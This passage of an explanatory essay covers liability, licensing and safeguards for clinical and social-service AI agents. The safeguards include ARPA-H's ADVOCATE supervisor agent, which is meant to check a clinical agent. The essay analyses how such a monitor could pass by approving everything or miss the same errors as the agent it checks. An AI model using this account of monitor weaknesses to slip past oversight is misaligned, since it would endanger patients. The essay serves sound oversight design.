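On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association published a brief on liability for clinical AI. As the physician Azra Bihorac describes it in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the brief would assign responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for what they build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgment they can "meaningfully exercise".

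In the methotrexate case, this would put most of the responsibility on the developer and the hospital, since 30 seconds gives a physician little time to exercise judgment. The hospital would reply that the physician could have opened the letter or refused to work at that speed. The time available would not be enough to settle who was responsible, since even the unhurried physicians in the Pakistani trial missed planted errors. A court would learn more from evidence of how often other physicians catch the same error under the same conditions.

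The principle suits the association's members, who would share the cost of mistakes with companies and hospitals. Law360 reported that in May 2024 the association's president, Jesse Ehrenfeld, worried that new rules and guidance would make clinicians liable for biased algorithms, and thought responsibility should lie with whoever could best reduce the harm. The public also has good reason to support that view, because a developer can correct an error for everyone, while a careful physician can protect only her own patients.

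The threat of a lawsuit gives a company little reason to prevent errors if few patients sue. In 1991 Russell Localio and colleagues estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that fewer than 2 percent of negligent injuries in New York hospitals led to a malpractice claim. Suppose an extra check costs a company $2 per prescription and prevents one $100,000 injury in every 20,000 prescriptions. The check prevents an average of $5 of harm per prescription, so a company that had to pay for all the harm would add it. If only 2 percent of injured patients claim, the check saves the company an average of 10 cents per prescription, which is less than the $2 it costs.

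### What the proposals would authorise

A licence could prevent some of these injuries before anyone has to sue. On 13 October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework for agents that take on clinical functions. Its main principle is that an agent should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework is built around four questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions.

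The framework uses the word "licensure", but a footnote defines this as permission for a system to work in a defined clinical capacity, not to practise medicine. In June the AMA adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). In November it adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician, according to its own *Who can be licensed as a physician?*.

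Eric Bressman and colleagues propose a licence modelled more closely on how clinicians qualify. Their proposal appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025 and is summarised in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* An AI system would first take an examination for each function it would perform, then work under supervision in an accredited health system, much as a new doctor does in residency. Once it was licensed, each hospital could still decide which functions to allow. Regulators would retest it every year, and could suspend it or require changes. The proposal treats AI this way because one model may interpret laboratory results, set doses and counsel patients, which Penn LDI considers closer to the work of a practitioner than of a medical device.

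Their division of liability is less convincing. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk functions, and the developer would become liable as the system gained autonomy. The clinician would therefore carry the most legal risk where errors do the most harm, even if she had no realistic chance of catching them.

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would go furthest. It is a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and it would create a new kind of health care provider, a company licensed to deliver care through AI. At the highest autonomy level, the AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a person supervising each case. A new company would get a two-year provisional licence. It would need malpractice insurance, and would have to tell patients that AI is treating them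 and preserve their right to human review. Iowa and Idaho each had a bill with the same category of provider, but neither passed.

| | American Medical Association | Bressman and colleagues | Cicero model act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator authorises | A defined clinical function of a system | A set of functions, for stated patients and at a stated level of autonomy | A company, as a health care provider |
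| Evidence | Evidence before use, then continued good performance | An examination for each function, a supervised pilot, then yearly tests | For a full licence, performance at least as good as a reasonably prudent human provider's |
| Supervision | Physicians | Clinicians, to a degree set for each function | A medical director for the whole service; at the highest level, nobody for each case |
| Who pays for harm | Developer, health system and physician, according to their control | Clinician and institution for higher-risk functions; developer as autonomy rises | The company and its insurer, with a cap on some damages under the provisional licence |

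The Federation of State Medical Boards, which brings together the 70 boards that license American physicians, has also shifted its focus from AI that doctors use to AI that works alone. Its earlier policy, FSMB (2024), emphasised human accountability when clinicians use AI. In May 2026 it set up a group on AI with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, 2026, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*). Landi (2026) reports in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* that the federation now wants physician-level standards and tighter oversight for AI that diagnoses conditions or renews prescriptions. These recommendations take effect only where state boards adopt them, and some boards have limited power to do so. Utah's medical board, for instance, could only advise on the prescribing pilots.

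### A function or a provider?

Under the American Medical Association's approach, an AI system that renews blood pressure drugs would need a regulator's permission for that function, and it would remain a tool within someone's medical practice. The developer would need further evidence before the system could also start new drugs. Under the Cicero act, the company behind the system would have patients of its own. Insurers could not refuse to pay for necessary care merely because AI delivered it, and the company would owe its patients a duty of loyalty, which would forbid steering them towards a treatment for profit.

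Supporters of the act emphasise access. In its shorter summary, the Cicero Institute says that patients often wait months for a specialist, and that licensed AI could take over routine diagnosis and screening. It also argues that someone harmed by an unregulated consumer app has no recourse, whereas a licensed company would have to be insured. This second argument is persuasive, because if a licensed company had prescribed the daily methotrexate, the patient could have sued one insured provider without first working out which of three parties was at fault.

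However, the act would not require a licence for many consumer apps. An app that only advises people about a chronic, non-critical illness would be exempt, even if patients use it without a doctor.

Bihorac mainly objects that a physician's licence binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask for an explanation. Under the act, software makes the decision, the company can only be fined or lose its licence, and the physician who serves as medical director is not automatically liable for what the software does. Nurses and physicians quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, from the American union AFT, fear weaker protection for patients and the loss of human relationships in care. Still, losing a licence could be a stronger penalty for a company than for a doctor, because suspending the company would stop every copy of a faulty system on the same day. It would also leave all of the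 company's patients without care, so the act requires a plan for winding down the service.

The act's deadlines and voting rules are harder to defend. In the September version that Bihorac describes, if the state does not decide on an application within 90 days, the company automatically gets a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. A rule that restricts what AI providers may do needs approval from two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor. In the August text, that board has nine members: four health professionals, one representative of the public and four experts in fields such as AI, ethics or patient safety. A two-thirds vote takes six members, so the four experts could block a restriction that everyone else wanted. The four health professionals could also block a restriction, but they are more likely to support one.

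The limit on damages also matters for value-laden decisions because it applies to non-economic damages, which compensate for suffering and loss of enjoyment of life, not for medical bills or lost wages. A retired patient who spends her last two months in hospital against her wishes loses no wages, and her insurer may have paid the bills, so almost all of her loss is non-economic. Many states already cap these damages for human doctors, so the act would extend an existing weakness to a new kind of provider.

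The act's standard of performance has a similar gap. When physicians reasonably disagree about a choice, a prudent provider might have chosen either option. A system that recommended the treatment offering the longest survival to every cancer patient could therefore meet the standard in each case, when judged separately, while ignoring every patient's wishes. A regulator could detect this by reversing the patient's wishes in test cases, as Chandak and colleagues did.

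A state also cannot decide by itself that clinical AI is, in the act's words, "a professional clinical service rather than a federally regulated commercial device". If federal law treats the software as a device, the company needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission whatever licence the state has issued. Cheney (2025) reports that the Healthy Technology Act, a bill before Congress, would let AI prescribe only if state law and the agency both allowed it.

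Both sides stand to gain from the rules they propose. The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026) promises "legal certainty for investors" and openings for start-ups, which would not have to wait years for federal clearance. In its model act, the institute accuses the established professions of using regulation to protect their incomes. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) does give physicians a central part in deciding which responsibilities remain theirs. A regulator with no stake in either side would be a better judge. In a discussion published by Penn LDI, Bergman proposes a federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight to certify autonomous systems, although developers' fees would fund it.

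The strongest parts of the two approaches are compatible. A state could authorise one function at a time, based on published evidence, and still require the company to carry insurance and owe its duties directly to patients. This would require neither an automatic licence nor a cap on damages.

### When the state makes the decision

Licensing offers less to social services. Benefits officers seldom hold a professional licence, so no existing system could be extended to an agent that does their work. The government would also be licensing its own software. When the government loses in court, taxpayers pay, as they did in Australia for the Robodebt settlements.

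American law gives families more recourse when a child protection agency wrongly removes a child than when it wrongly leaves one at home. The agency must soon justify a removal to a judge, but it may face no comparable challenge when it leaves a child at home. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a Wisconsin county had not violated the Constitution when it left a four-year-old boy with a father it had reason to suspect of beating him. The father then beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. State law sometimes allows a negligence claim, but immunities often protect public agencies. If an AI agent closed neglect reports by itself, its mistakes would therefore be the kind for which the agency is least likely to answer in court.

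Social work regulators mostly hold the individual responsible. Under Social Work England's 2019 professional standards, social workers are accountable for their own decisions and must clarify who is accountable for work they delegate. The regulator can remove a social worker from its register, but it has no such power over a council that buys an unreliable tool and gives staff ten minutes to check its output. In the United States, the Association of Social Work Boards, whose members license social workers, helped write standards on technology in 2017, well before language-model agents existed. The National Association of Social Workers, a professional body, not a regulator, signed the Public Citizen letter to ask for human review that is "substantive, not symbolic". The letter covers AI in medicine, not benefits or child protection.

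Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme, or another named official, responsible for meeting the directive's requirements. Unlike a caseworker, that official can change the workload, delay the launch or withdraw the software.

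## Which safeguards go beyond reviewing each case?

An official who can change a caseworker's workload or withdraw the software also needs ways to prevent harm without relying on someone to check each decision, and a way to find out whether the checking works. Some safeguards restrict the agent, while others test its reviewers, help the people affected, or detect when the system's performance declines.

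### Limits and logs

The simplest safeguard is to make some actions impossible. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, recommends giving each agent only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that drafts requests to insurers needs to read a patient's diagnoses but not to change the medication list, so the records system should block it from doing so. The block works even if the agent misunderstands its instructions. But many vendors request broad access because it simplifies installation, and a hospital that agrees loses much of the protection.

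A permitted action can still be wrong for the patient. Atman Health, which is developing an agent for heart failure, therefore also restricts how the agent reaches decisions. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) reports that a language model talks to patients and interprets records, while a separate program with more than 9,000 explicit criteria makes the clinical decisions. Cardiologists can inspect those criteria. The program will still make bad decisions if the language model misreads a blood test or if no criterion covers something the patient cares about.

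The guide also recommends logging which agent did what, when and for which patient. A log would help a hospital trace an error like the daily methotrexate prescription, but it is less useful for omissions. It might show that an agent opened the cancer patient's notes and wrote a summary, but someone would have to compare the two to notice that the summary left out her remark about wanting to be at home.

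### An AI system that supervises another

A second AI system could check every action, which people rarely have time to do. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, is paying for such a system in its ADVOCATE programme. The programme's clinical agent will manage patients with heart failure or a recent heart attack between appointments and change some prescriptions without a clinician's approval. ARPA-H's *Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), which invited proposals in January, says the supervising agent is meant to "get past the current paradigm" of clinicians approving outputs first.

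The supervisor will read what the patient reports and what the clinical agent proposes. It must estimate how accurate and certain the proposal is, how ill the patient is, and the risks of acting and of not acting. It then either lets the action proceed or sends it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor must stop the agent and switch it to a safe mode. ARPA-H requires developers to train the two agents independently, partly so that the supervisor does not simply agree with the agent it checks.

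In September 2026 ARPA-H announced the teams and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc are each developing a clinical agent, and Stanford University is developing the supervisor. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in their health systems, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will be the outside evaluator. The clinical agents' developers must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their awards. Randomised studies with patients come after that, so there are no results yet.

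The programme's accuracy target for the supervisor could be too easy to meet. By the end of the second year, the clinical agent should make serious errors less than 3 percent of the time, and the supervisor should score above 95 percent for its "ability to ascertain accuracy". If that score means the share of all actions judged correctly, and the agent meets its own target, a supervisor that approved everything would score above 97 percent and pass. Separate targets for missed errors and false alarms would prevent this. Out of 10,000 actions with 300 serious errors, a supervisor that caught 95 percent of the errors would miss 15. If it also stopped 5 percent of the sound actions, clinicians would receive 770 cases, 485 of them false alarms.

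A supervisor may also miss the same errors as the agent. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information from a paper. Psychology papers are very different from patient records, and the study did not measure false alarms. But the result is a reason to use more than one kind of checker, and to test in particular whether supervisors notice missing information.

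People should also check some of the cases the AI has not flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food benefit. When the software flagged only 60 percent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 by adding ordinary review. When it flagged all of those errors, the numbers were 21 and 27. These results depend on assumptions about how well the software and reviewers perform.

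### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's can reduce automation bias. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. Those who saw its recommendation first, even physicians, deferred to it more.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no overall benefit from having physicians judge a case before seeing the AI's analysis. In the trial, 70 American physicians saw an analysis by a customised GPT-4 either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85 percent and the others 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI scored nearly 90 percent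 by itself and the researchers had not planted errors in its advice, so following it usually helped. Judging first should help more when the advice is wrong.

Physicians' diagnoses also influenced the model. When it received a physician's three diagnoses before doing its own analysis, it included all three in 48 percent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 percent when it did its analysis first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore keep each hidden until both are complete.

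*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A hospital can then count how often clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result. In Everett's trial, some physicians judged cases before seeing the AI's analysis. After they saw it, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The method fails if busy reviewers enter a careless first answer because they know they can change it.

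### Planted errors and limits on caseload

Many airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell screeners whether they spotted them, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes. A hospital could also plant errors in an agent's drafts, as long as the software removed any that the reviewer missed before they reached a patient. This would measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, and the earlier model of when review is worthwhile depends largely on that share.

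That share can be low. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, primary care physicians checked AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the erroneous drafts without any edits, according to a summary by epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two-thirds of them on average. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of the planted errors and rejected 10 percent of the correct ratings.

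Planted errors might also make reviewers more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T that appeared in only a tenth of the displays. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 displays that contained a T and gave feedback on each. With two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each appeared in the added displays. Planting wrong doses may therefore do little to help physicians notice when a summary leaves out what the patient wants, so the planted errors should include such omissions. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen the images.

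Social agencies would have to use closed or invented files, since a false neglect report about a real family could do harm. Reviewers who know a file is closed may treat it differently from a live case.

A caseload limit would give more time to a physician who has only 30 seconds to review each prescription. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure made pathology professionals rely more heavily on an AI system's predictions. This supports a limit only indirectly, because the experiment did not test one. Reviewers might not use the extra time well, and patients will wait longer unless the hospital hires more reviewers.

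### What a low override rate means

Hospitals can track how often reviewers override the agent and how long each review takes. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that an override rate near zero may mean that reviewers are approving everything. It may also mean that the agent is very good.

Let e again be the agent's error rate and d the share of errors that the reviewer catches. If reviewers never overturn a correct output, the override rate is e × d. Consider two hospitals that each review 10,000 cases and record 90 overrides:

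| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors | 100 | 900 |
| Share caught | 90% | 10% |
| Overrides | 90 | 90 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 810 |

Both hospitals have an override rate of 0.9 percent, but 81 times as many errors get through at Hospital B. Planted errors would reveal the difference. If Hospital B's reviewers caught only 10 percent of them, the hospital could divide 90 by 0.1 and estimate that its agent had made 900 errors. This assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

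Short review times help identify the most careless reviews, since nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. A long review is weaker evidence of care, because the reviewer may have left the screen open while doing something else. Managers should avoid setting a minimum override rate, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good outputs. An override in a value-laden decision may reflect a disagreement about values, so managers would need to read the reasons for overrides as well as count them.

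### Notice, reasons and appeal

Contestability means that affected people can, in practice, learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. Their challenges can reveal errors that nobody inside the agency could notice. For example, the mother in the neglect case could explain that her sister usually looks after the children.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York had to offer people a hearing before stopping their welfare payments. Recipients were entitled to timely notice with reasons, a chance to question opposing witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker who would explain the result. Payments continued until the hearing, so people who were still eligible did not lose the money they lived on while waiting to make their case. An AI agent could write the notice, but the reasons in it have to be the real basis for the decision and specific enough to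 check. For example, a claimant can disprove "you earned $2,000 in March" more easily than "your circumstances have changed".

Appeals often succeed, but few people make them. According to KFF, a US health policy research organisation, private Medicare plans fully or partly refused 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of these refusals, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of those they reconsidered. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved.

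An agency can partly make up for this by looking for similar cases whenever an appeal succeeds, which Australia's human services department failed to do during Robodebt. Whoever hears the appeal also needs the power to reject the rule or have it changed, which Dutch judges thought they lacked.

A human alternative lets people deal with a person from the start, which helps those who cannot use the software or would not tell a machine about violence at home. The choice means little if the agent answers overnight and the wait for a person is six weeks, so an agency should measure both waiting times.

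### A public say in the values

Appeals usually come after someone has chosen the thresholds and priorities. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how the public influenced that choice in the US kidney transplant system. In 2007, planners presented a formula that would have ranked patients largely by how many extra years of life a transplant would give them. It was expected to add more years of life in total, but it would have shifted kidneys from older patients to younger ones, and many people objected.

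The system that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. It uses expected survival mainly for the best 20 percent of kidneys, which go first to the 20 percent of patients likely to live longest with a transplant. It also counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joined the waiting list much later. This particularly helped Black patients, who had often joined late.

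The objectors changed a value judgment that better survival predictions could not have settled. But the redesign took about a decade, and transplant professionals did most of the work. People on dialysis several days a week have little time for committee meetings, so an agency that wants their views may have to pay them and meet them at their clinics. Participation also achieves little if the public can comment only on details. Many members of Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients opposed scoring people at all, but the city went ahead with its pilot.

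### Detecting decline and reducing autonomy

An agent may become less reliable when its developer updates the model or when different patients start to use it. Yang argues in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* that incident reports are a poor way to detect this decline, because it can continue for a long time before anyone notices a distinct event to report. Staff often fail to report even obvious harm. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only about 14 percent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Incident reports can still reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to measure.

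To detect drift, a hospital can rerun a fixed set of test cases after every update and have clinicians review a random sample of recent decisions, as Utah plans to do. It should also decide in advance which results would lead it to reduce the agent's autonomy. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends specifying when the agent will pause automatically, who can pause or restart it, how staff will do the agent's work in the meantime, and how often they will test the plan.

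Suppose a clinic samples 100 prescription renewals a month from an agent that makes serious errors in 1 percent of cases. The clinic decides that four or more errors in one month's sample will return the agent to human-in-the-loop approval. If the error rate stays at 1 percent, chance alone will trigger the rule in about 2 percent of months. If the rate rises to 5 percent, the first month's sample has a 74 percent chance of triggering the rule. If the rate only doubles to 2 percent, the chance is 14 percent in the first month and about 60 percent within six months. A larger sample would detect the smaller increase sooner but take clinicians more time.

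A rule fixed in advance makes it harder to explain away bad results once the clinic depends on the agent. But the clinic cannot follow the rule if it has dismissed the nurses who would take over, so it has to keep enough trained staff even while the agent works well.

### Six interventions for medical agents

*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a proposal for agents that make medical decisions with little or no human oversight. In its hypothetical example, a 67-year-old with advanced pancreatic cancer wants a third line of treatment whatever the prognosis, but the agent recommends palliative care.

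Bisson and colleagues do not report testing any of the six interventions, but similar measures have been studied. For patient preference profiles, the most relevant evidence comes from SUPPORT, a 1995 American trial of 4,804 seriously ill hospital patients. Nurses asked patients in the intervention group what they wanted and gave their physicians the answers and estimates of survival. The physicians became no better at knowing which patients did not want resuscitation, and the patients spent just as long in intensive care.

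| Intervention | How it would work | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical reasoning module | A program discusses the agent's decisions with it and records the trade-offs | ADVOCATE's supervisor, which will check safety and accuracy; no results yet |
| Human override conditions | High-risk or irreversible decisions go to a named person | Tests of escalation, in which some models missed many cases |
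| Patient preference profiles | The agent uses advance directives and surveys of the patient's values, and updates them | SUPPORT, which found no benefit from giving physicians similar information |
| Tools for ethics committees | Templates and training help hospital committees review agents' decisions | No test reported in the proposal |
| Shared ethical test cases | An international group maintains cases for testing agents before and after launch | Smaller collections, such as Chandak and colleagues' 50 dilemmas |
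| Regulatory sandboxes | Regulators allow limited use with real patients under close monitoring | Utah's pilots, whose published results mainly measure agreement with physicians |

The ethical reasoning module is the least convincing of the six. Regulators would have to approve it, and because the principles of medical ethics are unranked, this would in effect mean approving one program's way of weighing them for every patient. The module and the agent could also both recommend palliative care while the patient still wanted treatment. An override condition would help more in that case because it would send the decision to a person even when the two programs gave the same recommendation. Bisson and colleagues would allow that person to be the patient.
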